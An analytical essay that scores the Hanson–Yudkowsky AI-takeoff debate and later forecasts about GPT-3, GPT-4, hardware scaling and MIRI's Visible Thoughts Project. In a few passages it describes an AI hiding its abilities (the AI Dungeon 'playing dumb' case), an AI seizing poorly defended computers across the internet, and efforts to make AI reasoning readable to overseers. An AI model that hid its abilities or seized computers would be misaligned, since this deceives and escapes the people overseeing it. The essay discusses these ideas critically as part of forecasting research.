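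A whole-brain emulation would be a detailed scan of a human brain, running on a computer. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come first, but 1a3orn gives him only a little credit, because both men were very unsure about dates and Hanson favoured emulation only slightly. Suppose Hanson gave AI a 45 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80 percent. AI coming first would then favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8, which is far weaker evidence than the factor of 10 between Ada and Ben.

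### Whether AIs and their builders would share

If AIs can easily trade what they have learned, they will tend to advance together. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard, even between two AIs of the same design. On page 278 he imagined that each of them sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it, and builds further thoughts on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect "written in a different language". He expected AIs of different designs to have even more trouble. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converge, and that sharing would get easier as AI designs converged.

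1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner. Nearly all leading systems are now neural networks, and most use a single design, the transformer. Developers reuse what a network has learned on one task for another, and adapt language models to handle images. They can even merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their parameters $\theta$ one by one:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac12\left(\theta_A+\theta_B\right).$$

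This call surprised several commenters. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly discard old systems and train new ones from scratch. Another objected that averaging only works for networks that shared a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Others replied that researchers were already joining separately trained networks, and that hobbyists routinely passed abilities from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on its output.

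Hanson was right that designs would converge, and it was a good prediction at a time when Yudkowsky could find hardly any two designs at an AI conference that could have exchanged anything. Whether separately trained networks can swap concepts is less settled than 1a3orn's score suggests, and the story of the apple holds up fairly well on that question.

Hanson has a stronger case on whether one project's improvements help the others. Yudkowsky had said that improvements wouldn't spread between AI projects if their architectures stayed completely incompatible, but the architectures have become more alike. Improving the transformer now helps with speech, text and images. Since this success follows from the same convergence as Hanson's first, counting it as a second full point exaggerates his lead.

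### Computing power

Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (p. 628), though he could not rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start. In 1988 Hans Moravec had forecast the computing power of 2008 almost exactly, and had judged that supercomputers of that year would match the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that this much computing power was far more than necessary (p. 257). He thought one could build a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a superintelligent designer could manage with substantially less. He argued that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons firing only about a hundred times a second must force it to use inefficient methods.

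He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it, so it should not count as a considered forecast. But he said similar things throughout the debate. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497).

Hanson's phrase describes what happened next well. 1a3orn argues that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, mattered mainly because its creators wrote it to run on graphics chips. This let them train a much larger network in about a week. The computing power developers used for training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Even a startup considered frugal in 2023 needed a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

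Yudkowsky had not dismissed hardware altogether. On pages 261 to 263 he imagined an AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, until it seized poorly defended computers all over the internet. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might buy such an AI only a tenfold increase in its speed of improvement. If speed $v$ follows a power of computing power $C$, his guess implies

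$$v\propto C^{1/4},\qquad\text{since } 10{,}000^{1/4}=10.$$

Doubling every six months for eight years makes 16 doublings, or a factor of 65,536, and the fourth root of that is 16. His guess was about an AI improving itself, so it is not a forecast of human research in the 2010s. But even someone who believed hardware gave such poor returns could have expected a lot from it if he had foreseen how much companies would buy.

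Some commenters defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. People in 2008 who were given today's chips but not the research papers might eventually invent the transformer, while people given the papers but not the chips might get far fairly quickly, because so much hardware was of little use until somebody had the right algorithm. Algorithms were necessary, but researchers found out which ones kept improving at scale by running them at scale, and the 2008 researchers with the papers would soon have wanted more machines. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI needed so much hardware because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of computer science. He may be right, but on that view no amount of spending on chips could count as evidence against him.

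Evidence from 2026 has not changed the verdict. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Algorithms have improved too, and many people believe that a long series of small improvements has made language models several orders of magnitude more efficient. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, called this account somewhat misleading in a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that, to the extent that it is true, the gains come from features peculiar to language models, particularly their reliance on data and computing power. If he is right, part of the apparent algorithmic progress is better use of a great deal of hardware, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

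The best recent evidence on Yudkowsky's side is how little it costs to run a trained model on hard problems. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. However, OpenAI first had to train that model on vastly more hardware than any desktop contains, whereas the machine from 1996 was supposed to be enough.

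### Human knowledge

Hanson thought people owe most of their power to accumulated culture. He said on page 449 that if somebody gave a few humans better brains and isolated them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from other animals, which had a head start of millions of years and lost to a species with a better brain.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself and became stronger than the versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky wrote that it had improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and that this looked far more like his hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson thought the result was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much human content.

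1a3orn adds that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated and lifelike game, did need human games to get started. More importantly, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. Google's paper on PaLM 2 lists 18 people for work on the data, more than it lists for the architecture. In 2023, 1a3orn left the question open, saying Hanson should gain a little if language models mattered more for general AI than AlphaGo Zero did. They have since mattered much more, so Hanson deserves more credit than 1a3orn gave him.

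But Hanson's argument against a sudden rise in AI required human knowledge to be slow to acquire as well as important. Yudkowsky saw this in 2017 and challenged his opponents to write down the assumption that an AI could not quickly absorb what people had taken centuries to learn, and to watch for evidence against it. Language models then absorbed a large part of that knowledge within months of training. Hanson was right that general AI would need human knowledge, but Yudkowsky was right that this would not slow it down much.

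### Few insights or many

Yudkowsky thought about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and at one point said there might be only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. 1a3orn leans towards Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was much more computing power, plus the engineering to make it work, and offered to bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas.

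A later post on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Six is well within Yudkowsky's ten. However, a list of landmarks will always be short, and this one leaves out the small fixes Hanson was talking about. Neither man explained how to count an insight, so I doubt anyone can settle this.

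Yudkowsky cared how many deep insights AI required because, if it needed only a few, a small group might find them and build it alone. The Singularity Institute hoped to be that group. Whether a small group could do this is easier to check than the number of insights. In the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Paul Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had perhaps 30 staff when it released GPT-2 and 60 at the time of GPT-3, and that in software a team of ten often beats a team of a thousand. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but said it was very far from taking over the world.

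Ten months later Zack M. Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had moved away from it in general, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders. The size of the winning team is one of Hanson's better points and matters more than the number of insights, but the score doesn't list it separately.

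### How far to trust the verdict

1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for him. 1a3orn also drew a lesson from the methods the two men used. Hanson relied on economic ideas with a record of successful predictions, such as the tendency of products to converge on a standard, while Yudkowsky used new ideas fitted to the history of evolution and the size of skulls. Most of the predictions about hardware that Yudkowsky drew from those ideas failed.

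Seven claims are a small sample, two of them overlap, and 1a3orn admits to skimming the parts of the volume that seemed irrelevant. Other knowledgeable readers weigh the same material differently. One who looked through the debate again thought Yudkowsky did better overall. This reader counted Yudkowsky's dismissal of "dumb, scaled, connectionist architectures" as a major mistake but thought the rest of Yudkowsky's case could be repaired, and could not see how to defend Hanson's. Christiano credited Yudkowsky on how important AI would become and on general-purpose engineering, and Hanson on the size of the projects. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote a 2022 post on how far to defer to Yudkowsky, also thought Hanson was more nearly right about computing power and data.

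In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2023, one reviewer took the continuing disagreement as the main lesson. The reviewer wrote that astrologers are skilled at writing things that will later look like correct predictions, and that this is a different skill from forecasting. If people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out, the reviewer argued, it may have been astrology. That seems too harsh for Cyc or computing power, where the two men made clearly different claims and one of them was wrong, but it is about right for the number of insights.

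### Whether GPT-3 proved Yudkowsky's point

In his 2021 conversations with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that language models supported his side of the debate. As he remembered it, Hanson had thought an AI would need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky had replied that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. GPT-3 then turned out to have a simpler architecture than he had argued for and wider abilities than he had expected from a complex one. He concluded that, on an "Eliezer-Robin axis", the truth was even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

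1a3orn searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The nearest passage is about an AI that matches people at one difficult job, such as biology research. Yudkowsky thought that building such an AI without making it able to learn many other jobs would be like having a global economy that could manufacture only toasters. This implies that human-level AI will be broad, but not that a simple design will be enough. His belief in a few deep insights doesn't imply that either, since rockets depend on a few principles and are still complicated machines.

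By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that he had defended complex architectures, as he certainly had in his 2002 paper. So by his own account GPT-3 counted against him on simplicity, even if it counted more heavily against Hanson. He also chose that axis after seeing the result. On an axis running from clever algorithms to old methods with more hardware, GPT-3 would sit at Hanson's end.

Still, Hanson's record on this question is worse, and 1a3orn's score leaves out the clearest evidence. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", because Cyc is more structured and so easier to parse. During the original exchange, another reader agreed with Hanson and asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore Cyc and go "straight to reading Wikipedia's tagsoup", then Google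 Books and the open web. That is close to how developers trained GPT-3. Davis also quoted Hanson's opinion that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from just raw data and a suitable mathematical design.

Both statements are specific, and language models count heavily against both. The one about Cyc comes from the comments under Hanson's post, which the volume reprints only in part, so anyone scoring the debate from the volume alone could easily have missed it. GPT-3 should have surprised Hanson's followers more than Yudkowsky's, because it learned from ordinary text and was good at many things. Yudkowsky can fairly take credit for that much. But nothing in the debate suggests he expected a network trained to predict text to achieve this, and Davis himself warned that judging afterwards who was "less surprised" is not the same as having a forecasting record.

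### Whether the old picture fits a later kind of AI

Byrnes thinks the critics are claiming victory too early. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them, and that a different kind of AI that works more like the human brain will. It would come close to the "brain in a box in a basement" of the 2011 debate. His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and learns everything from vision to physics. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and people with that same design invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which nobody has yet found.

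His estimates are nearly as bold as Yudkowsky's. He thinks one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI and also train it in under $2\times10^{22}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the $2\times10^{25}$ used to train GPT-4. Once the new method did anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and would follow within about two years. He guessed in 2025 that all this was probably 5 to 25 years away. Unlike Yudkowsky, he does not think the sudden rise depends on the AI improving itself. He argues that by the time it was good enough at AI research to do so, it would already be good at everything else.

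He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero, which had to work its way up from nothing but needed little extra effort to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. A commenter answered that people would first have a weak and wasteful version of the new method. They would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models, so that progress would be more gradual. The commenter also estimated that the climb from a skilled human Go player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computing power. That is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations on the scale of human ability. Near the top human level, the commenter expected AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take

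$$10^{5.5/1.2}\approx 38{,}000$$

times more computing power. Nobody could conceal that in a basement.

Byrnes wrote that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text and that this has a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain research tools, like a programmer's editing software, and never to become autonomous researchers. That expectation was wrong, at least for mathematics. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, as *hurtling through 2026* reports. His claim about the limits of imitation may still be true, because developers had gone beyond imitation by training models on problems with checkable answers.

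Byrnes still holds the main claim. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs keep getting better too, and they are not going to take over the world. Language models may likewise improve without limit at some things while staying bad at others that matter. This version is harder to refute, because a defender can always move on to whatever the models still can't do. But in 2025 he had named one fairly definite test: an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. Until language models do that or something comparable, his theory remains possible.

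Byrnes's argument gives Yudkowsky no credit for GPT-3, though. A defender who uses it to excuse the failed predictions about hardware can't also claim that GPT-3 proved Hanson wrong and Yudkowsky right.

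## What Yudkowsky and Bensinger conceded about GPT-3 and GPT-4

Yudkowsky began citing GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson in 2020, about a year before he described the "Eliezer-Robin axis" to Ngo. After someone got GPT-3 to write a working app from a short description, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nobody had trained it on that problem specifically, and claimed "a substantial victory of my model" over Hanson's. He did not mention whether he had expected a system like GPT-3 himself. Over the next three years he told Ngo, and then two interviewers, that AI had gone further than he expected.

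### Reactions in 2020

A LessWrong writer tried to fill in the argument behind the tweet. Nobody had built any knowledge of app-writing into GPT-3, so the ability had to come from scale, and more scale might carry a later network to general intelligence rather abruptly. GPT-3 was also very useful although nobody had a reliable way to make it do what its users wanted, so companies might build powerful systems before they knew how to align them. The point about alignment has held up well, but the argument for an abrupt leap is weaker. OpenAI got these abilities by building a far larger network than GPT-2, and a leap that requires so much scaling is not the kind that lets one project get far ahead of the others.

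Yudkowsky's other reaction concerned AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A player had tried to teach a character called John to recognize balanced parentheses, and John kept getting them wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that GPT-3 was predicting how the story would continue, not trying to make John look clever, so it might have understood parentheses and written John as someone who didn't. He thought this might be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it was, and offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could say definitively whether that had happened. He didn't expect to pay, because nobody could tell what GPT-3 was "thinking".

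Readers on LessWrong were not very impressed. One thought it obvious that GPT-3 would sometimes act dumber than it could. Another spent a long time in the game with imaginary calculators and a simulated Python program, which had no reason to play dumb, and found that they couldn't reliably handle parentheses either. A third proposed a cleaner test, which was to give GPT-3 the same problem with a smart character and with a dumb one, and compare

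$$P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{smart character})\quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{dumb character}).$$

If the first number is much higher, GPT-3 has an ability that it doesn't always use. But this would not show that it had worked out the right answer and hidden it, the possibility that interested Yudkowsky.

He was probably wrong about John. But two years before Janus called such models simulators, he understood what kind of thing a text predictor is. He deserves only modest credit for this, because several of the people arguing with him understood it too.

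### "Some evidence" for Amodei

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in an online chat moderated by Soares. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) called the published logs "relatively unedited and raw", so it would be unfair to treat every line as a considered forecast. One advantage of the logs is that Yudkowsky was writing before ChatGPT or GPT-4 existed.

Ngo opened by asking how strongly GPT-3 supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which seemed to him close to Christiano's, because Dario Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3. Amodei had led research at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions of his own, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before it became fully general. "Not especially that come to mind?" he answered. He added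 that on his view of the future he wasn't supposed to know such things, apart from "a rare flash of predictability".

Anyone who reads a forecast of GPT-3 into the 2008 posts therefore claims more for Yudkowsky than he claimed for himself. Later in the chat he set a good standard for judging forecasts. He said that if somebody went back and drew a graph on which AI progress looked smooth, he would not be very impressed unless people at the time had used that graph to predict the right abilities. He followed this standard when he credited Amodei, but less well when he claimed victory over Hanson.

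He also set a limit on how far GPT-3 had moved him. It was not enough to convince him that one could extend the GPT design to $3\times10^{14}$ parameters, train it on $10^{13}$ samples, and get human-level performance. The numbers came from a recent publication by the funder Open Philanthropy, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computing general AI would need. GPT-3 had about $1.75\times10^{11}$ parameters, so the imagined model would be some 1,700 times larger. At $10^{16}$ operations per sample, its training would take

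$$10^{16}\times10^{13}=10^{29}$$

operations, or about 5,000 times the $2\times10^{25}$ that Byrnes gives for GPT-4.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with the brain was nearly worthless. People know in detail how bodies and computers use energy, so nobody estimates one's energy use from the other's. He expected that anyone who knew how the first general AI would use computing power would stop looking to the brain for an estimate. He said he had specific ideas about how to build such an AI without just stacking more layers. He wouldn't reveal them because publishing correct ideas would do the world a disservice, and wrong ones would make a bad argument. Withholding them may have been responsible, but it means nobody can check them or give him credit for them.

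Ngo replied that learning more details had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once thought humanity's rapid rise showed that AI would also rise rapidly, but he came to think the human rise depended partly on a sudden growth of culture, which AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have other advantages, since people could run more and more of an AI but cannot add more brain to a person. Ngo objected that in 2021 it was difficult to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power while it worked on a question. Yudkowsky thought this weakness meant such designs would likely need better versions, which would plausibly come before general intelligence.

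That was one of his better guesses. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step, so using more computing power to answer a question often improves the answer. They also have many copies of a model work together. But developers kept GPT-3's basic design, and much of the improvement came from new kinds of training.

Yudkowsky's doubt about the giant GPT is harder to judge. Developers added reinforcement learning to the strongest systems of late 2026, so those systems don't show what pure scaling would have achieved, and his doubt may still be correct as he stated it. But someone who was unsure about a training run 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's would not have expected much from GPT-4.

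### "Not Science Yet"

Most of the chat was about whether systems like GPT-3 could ever do science. Ngo argued that the brains of village idiots and Einsteins are built in nearly the same way. He expected AI to become better at research than a village idiot before it was fully general, so he thought it would be strange for every such system to stall in the small gap between the idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that they would stall *below* the village idiot, which Ngo said seemed like a strong prediction.

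They agreed to talk instead about a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a person was far beyond GPT-3, which he considered better read but shallow. He called it "basically just Not Science Yet" and ranked it below the "publication factories" that he thought turned out academic papers by rearranging plausible sentences. Ngo suggested giving such a person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both the person and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and said a fair contest would have the person read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practice writing more of them. When Ngo asked what percentage of people could beat GPT-3 after reading the textbook, Yudkowsky answered with a shrug.

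Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky said this would show no ability to do science if the model had found its points on the internet. He did not count well-reviewed papers either, because he didn't trust the reviewers. Ngo said the position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find a test on which they disagreed. He was right, because Yudkowsky had set aside every test except the discovery of something new.

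AI has now passed that test in mathematics. By late 2026 it had proved major open conjectures using arguments it could not have found on the internet. Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 was fair, but the limitation he qualified with "yet" lasted only about five years.

The village-idiot prediction has fared worse, though how badly depends on what counts as general AI. If the systems of late 2026 are not general, the prediction was wrong, because AI without general intelligence has surpassed nearly everyone at mathematical research. If they are general, the prediction stands, but training very large networks by gradient descent has produced general intelligence with fewer new design ideas than Yudkowsky thought necessary. He therefore seems to have underestimated either what such systems could do without general intelligence or how well this training method could produce it.

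Ngo and Yudkowsky had similar views on mathematics. Ngo made what he called an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly." Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and noted that "Go has fallen and Math has not." He would have been astonished to learn that reaching the frontier of mathematics was harder for an AI than developing its own nanotechnology. AI has since reached that frontier but has not developed nanotechnology, so both had the order right. Ngo deserves somewhat more credit because he committed first. He also expected mathematics to need new techniques, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems is closer to how DeepMind trained its Go programs than to how OpenAI trained GPT-3.

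A few minutes before they turned to mathematics, Yudkowsky had tried to imagine being surprised by a headline about GPT-4 writing science papers that were actually correct. He was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen", and it didn't. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, did not test this because it added reinforcement learning. He also considered whether people in five years, which means about now, might find any way to get correct science papers out of shallow methods. He could not absolutely rule it out, but he suspected that a system able to do this would have learned shallow things that "add up to deep stuff".

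That answer is flawed because it labels a system deep or shallow only after seeing whether it can do science. Yudkowsky did suggest a separate sign of depth, that an AI able to invent nanotechnology ought to notice itself and the humans in the world. But a language model can talk about people and language models because both appear in its training text, so it is hard to tell when this sign has appeared.

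Yudkowsky did better with a looser expectation, that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that talked like people and were ambitious enough to run their own corporations, but were not much good at science. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI was settling open questions in mathematics less than four years later, which few people would call a long time. No AI has yet passed Byrnes's test of building up a billion-dollar company alone, so research mathematics came before independent ambition. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave some ground to people who expected gradual progress. He had come to think that the distance from village idiot to Einstein was wider than he used to believe, because DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best.

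Around that time he gave Christiano another guess, more substantive than most. He argued that GPT-3 wrote so well that it must contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, and that developers just hadn't found the right way to train for it. He thought that about 170 billion parameters would probably be enough and that the architecture might not need to change, but he wouldn't say when it would happen. Language models do now translate fluently, so this was a good forecast, and one surprisingly favourable to stacked layers. But Christiano answered that he wouldn't be surprised by good translation from a model of that size either. If both men thought the outcome likely, it is almost no evidence for one's views over the other's.

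Soares's forecast about programming and the bet on the mathematics olympiad had clearer terms.

### The interviews of 2023

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Yudkowsky gave two long interviews soon afterwards. In one, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled telling people that just stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 "is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". Fridman asked whether that meant his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes.

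A LessWrong writer cited this as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern asked which neural networks and requested the quotation, which turned out to be about transformers. Gwern thought Yudkowsky had doubted that deep learning, the latest of several waves of neural network research, would get from early successes like AlphaGo to general AI. That reading fits the words better. But another commenter, who had long believed in neural networks, had a good answer on the larger point. Saying that MIRI's thinkers merely considered other approaches safer is not much of a defense if no other approach ever had a chance.

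Fridman also asked Yudkowsky whether he would know general intelligence when he saw it. Yudkowsky said he had expected the answer to be clearer by the time anybody asked. He had pictured more discoveries on the scale of the transformer, then a final one that would make a system more clearly general. Instead, he said, OpenAI had taken "probably basically the same architecture", applied what he guessed was 20 times as much computing power, and gotten something that was perhaps just barely general. One listener concluded that AI was developing more gradually than Yudkowsky had expected.

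This admission is more damaging than the one about layers. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued for years about whether AI would improve smoothly or in a sudden step, and Christiano's view would lead one to expect a half-general system. Its arrival isn't decisive, because in 2021 Yudkowsky had told Ngo to expect "some weird thresholds" somewhere in the history of AI, and such a threshold could still lie ahead. But he had expected general intelligence itself to come with one.

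Yudkowsky repeated the main admission to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, saying that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had thought the approach would go, and that it had been very hard to judge how fast such systems would gain abilities. He did not know what GPT-5 would be like, but he thought it more than 50 percent likely not to end the world. If he meant 60 percent, GPT-5's harmless arrival favours someone who was practically certain of it over him by a factor of $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. If he meant 95 percent, the factor is about 1.05, which makes little difference.

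By then he had also become vaguer about what was still missing. In his TED talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, Yudkowsky (2023) made a "wild guess" that AI would overtake humanity "after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). During the debate with Hanson, he had thought that about ten insights were needed. The zero is the most interesting part of the new guess, because it means he no longer ruled out getting there with existing methods. The guess is almost impossible to score as a forecast, because he gave no date and people could argue endlessly about whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a breakthrough of that size.

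Rob Bensinger also acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good with language so early. But both men continued to reject the argument that a machine's good grasp of human values had made alignment much easier.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, once told an incredulous Yudkowsky that AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson said in his defence that Yudkowsky had not expected the advances to come "by pure scaling of neural networks" either, and seemed to have been waiting for somebody to discover a revolutionary key. This agrees with what Yudkowsky told Fridman. But Aaronson also wrote that he thinks every day about his failure to take seriously that AI might change civilization within a decade. Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would advance, but unlike Aaronson he had taken its potential to change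 civilization seriously all along.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI was paying attention to language models in the meantime. In November 2021, it offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of text adventures in which the author also writes down what the game master is thinking (MIRI 2021). In the sample, a new student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way to breakfast. According to the notes, the shout came from Morven, a Fire mage who has just seen a zombie, and the student's roommate Lior can recognize the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. After these notes, Lior speaks, hoping that nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

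The plan was to retrain a model such as GPT-3 to write the thoughts first and then the story from the thoughts. If this worked, an untrained observer should be able to read the thoughts and predict what would happen next, and changing a thought should change the story to match. MIRI wanted about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each. Each step would have about 250 words of thoughts and 50 of story, so one adventure would run to about 300,000 words and take a skilled author two months. MIRI would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten, and $1 million to anyone who could organize the production of 100 more.

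Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AIs having readable thoughts. But many other researchers' plans did depend on this, and he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how readable an AI's thoughts could be. He thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data, but that GPT-4 or a later system might be able to. He also thought it plausible that training on the data would make models more capable, so MIRI had first tried to do the work privately, in mid-2021. It made the project public after progress proved too slow.

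MIRI closed the project in May 2024. In *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) wrote that the idea had seemed "relatively promising" to MIRI's pessimistic leaders, "albeit still a longshot", and that they had also hoped the bounty would attract someone who could build an organization around it. Later that year, models that write out their reasoning before answering became prominent, and doing so made them much more capable, as Soares had suspected it might.

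The project is therefore the best evidence that MIRI's leaders saw something important in language models before most of the world had heard of them. It was specific, dated and backed with money. Others were publishing related work, as MIRI noted in its announcement. MIRI's leaders were wrong to think developers would need 30 million words from introspective novelists, because reinforcement learning could strengthen whatever written reasoning led to correct answers. The written thoughts may not reveal what the network is doing, and MIRI acknowledged from the start that its method left open how a model would produce them internally.

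### Whether the good news counted for enough

A LessWrong commenter sympathetic to MIRI described GPT-4 as "a small update" towards parts of alignment being easier and "a massive update" towards powerful AI being easier to build. Yudkowsky's public statements also stressed reasons for alarm more than reasons for reassurance. In his TED talk he called modern systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that nobody understands, and gave this as a main reason for alarm. He gave very little weight to their training on human writing, which many people found reassuring. Patel advertised his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, as covering "why LLMs make alignment harder".

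Patel had pressed Yudkowsky on whether an AI trained on human text was at least more likely to be aligned than one that evolved in a ruthless simulation, without any contact with human psychology. Yudkowsky agreed that it was, maybe by an order of magnitude, and then described the improvement as "0% instead of 0%".

A factor of ten is not a small piece of evidence. Treat it as multiplying the odds of success, and suppose that one person starts with odds of 1 to 9,999 and another with odds of 1 to 4:

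$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times10\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000},\qquad \frac14\times10=\frac{10}{4}.$$

The first person's estimate of the chance of success rises from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, so they still expect disaster, while the second person's rises from 20 percent to about 71, so they now expect success. Yudkowsky's reaction is consistent if he was already almost certain of failure, but someone who wasn't has no reason to share it. By his own rough estimate, a less pessimistic listener should have found language models very encouraging.

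The result also depends on what language models are compared with. Patel compared them with blind evolution, which Yudkowsky had always considered a terrible way to make a safe AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had hoped for a machine whose builders understood its goals and could check them. A large neural network is a great step backwards from that, so it was reasonable for him to take its success as very bad news. But the size of the loss depends on how likely the better machine was to be built in time. If there was never much chance of it, as people who had long believed in neural networks thought, then deep learning took away little beyond the hope itself.

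The commenter also defended MIRI by pointing out that it had always placed the hard problems at the human level and above, so good behaviour from weaker systems should not reassure anyone very much. That is fair as long as it applies to bad behaviour as well. In 2020, after a game character generated by GPT-3 failed to match parentheses, Yudkowsky congratulated OpenAI on demonstrating what could plausibly be an alignment failure. That example should also be discounted if GPT-3 was too weak for its successes to count.

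Two of the pessimistic points don't depend on how any weak system behaved. Researchers' poor understanding of their networks is a fact about the method, and it may matter more as the networks become more capable. If powerful AI is easier to build than Yudkowsky thought, there is also less time to make it safe. He was entitled to give the bad news more weight on those points. The argument about weak systems has less force every year, because AI that can prove major conjectures is no longer below human level at everything.

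## Two forecasts that could be checked: automated programming and the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky said in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, but he had never written down how far he expected such systems to go. Two other forecasts from those years are easier to check. In 2022 Nate Soares described a kind of automated programming that he would be surprised to see language models do. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had each given a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

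### "Until the end of days"

Soares and Yudkowsky often reject a plan for aligning AI because it needs an AI to do some difficult task, and they think any AI able to do it would already be dangerous. In the comments under a 2022 post by Soares about AIs that improve themselves, Christiano asked what kinds of tasks they had in mind. Soares granted that GPT-3 understood people well enough for a simple wish like rescuing someone from a burning building. But he thought it lacked the deeper understanding of consequences that fully automated programming or engineering would require.

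Christiano complained that nothing seemed to violate Soares's model "until the end of days". If so, he said, Soares was entitled to keep his opinion whatever language models did, but nobody else had a reason to adopt it without further argument.

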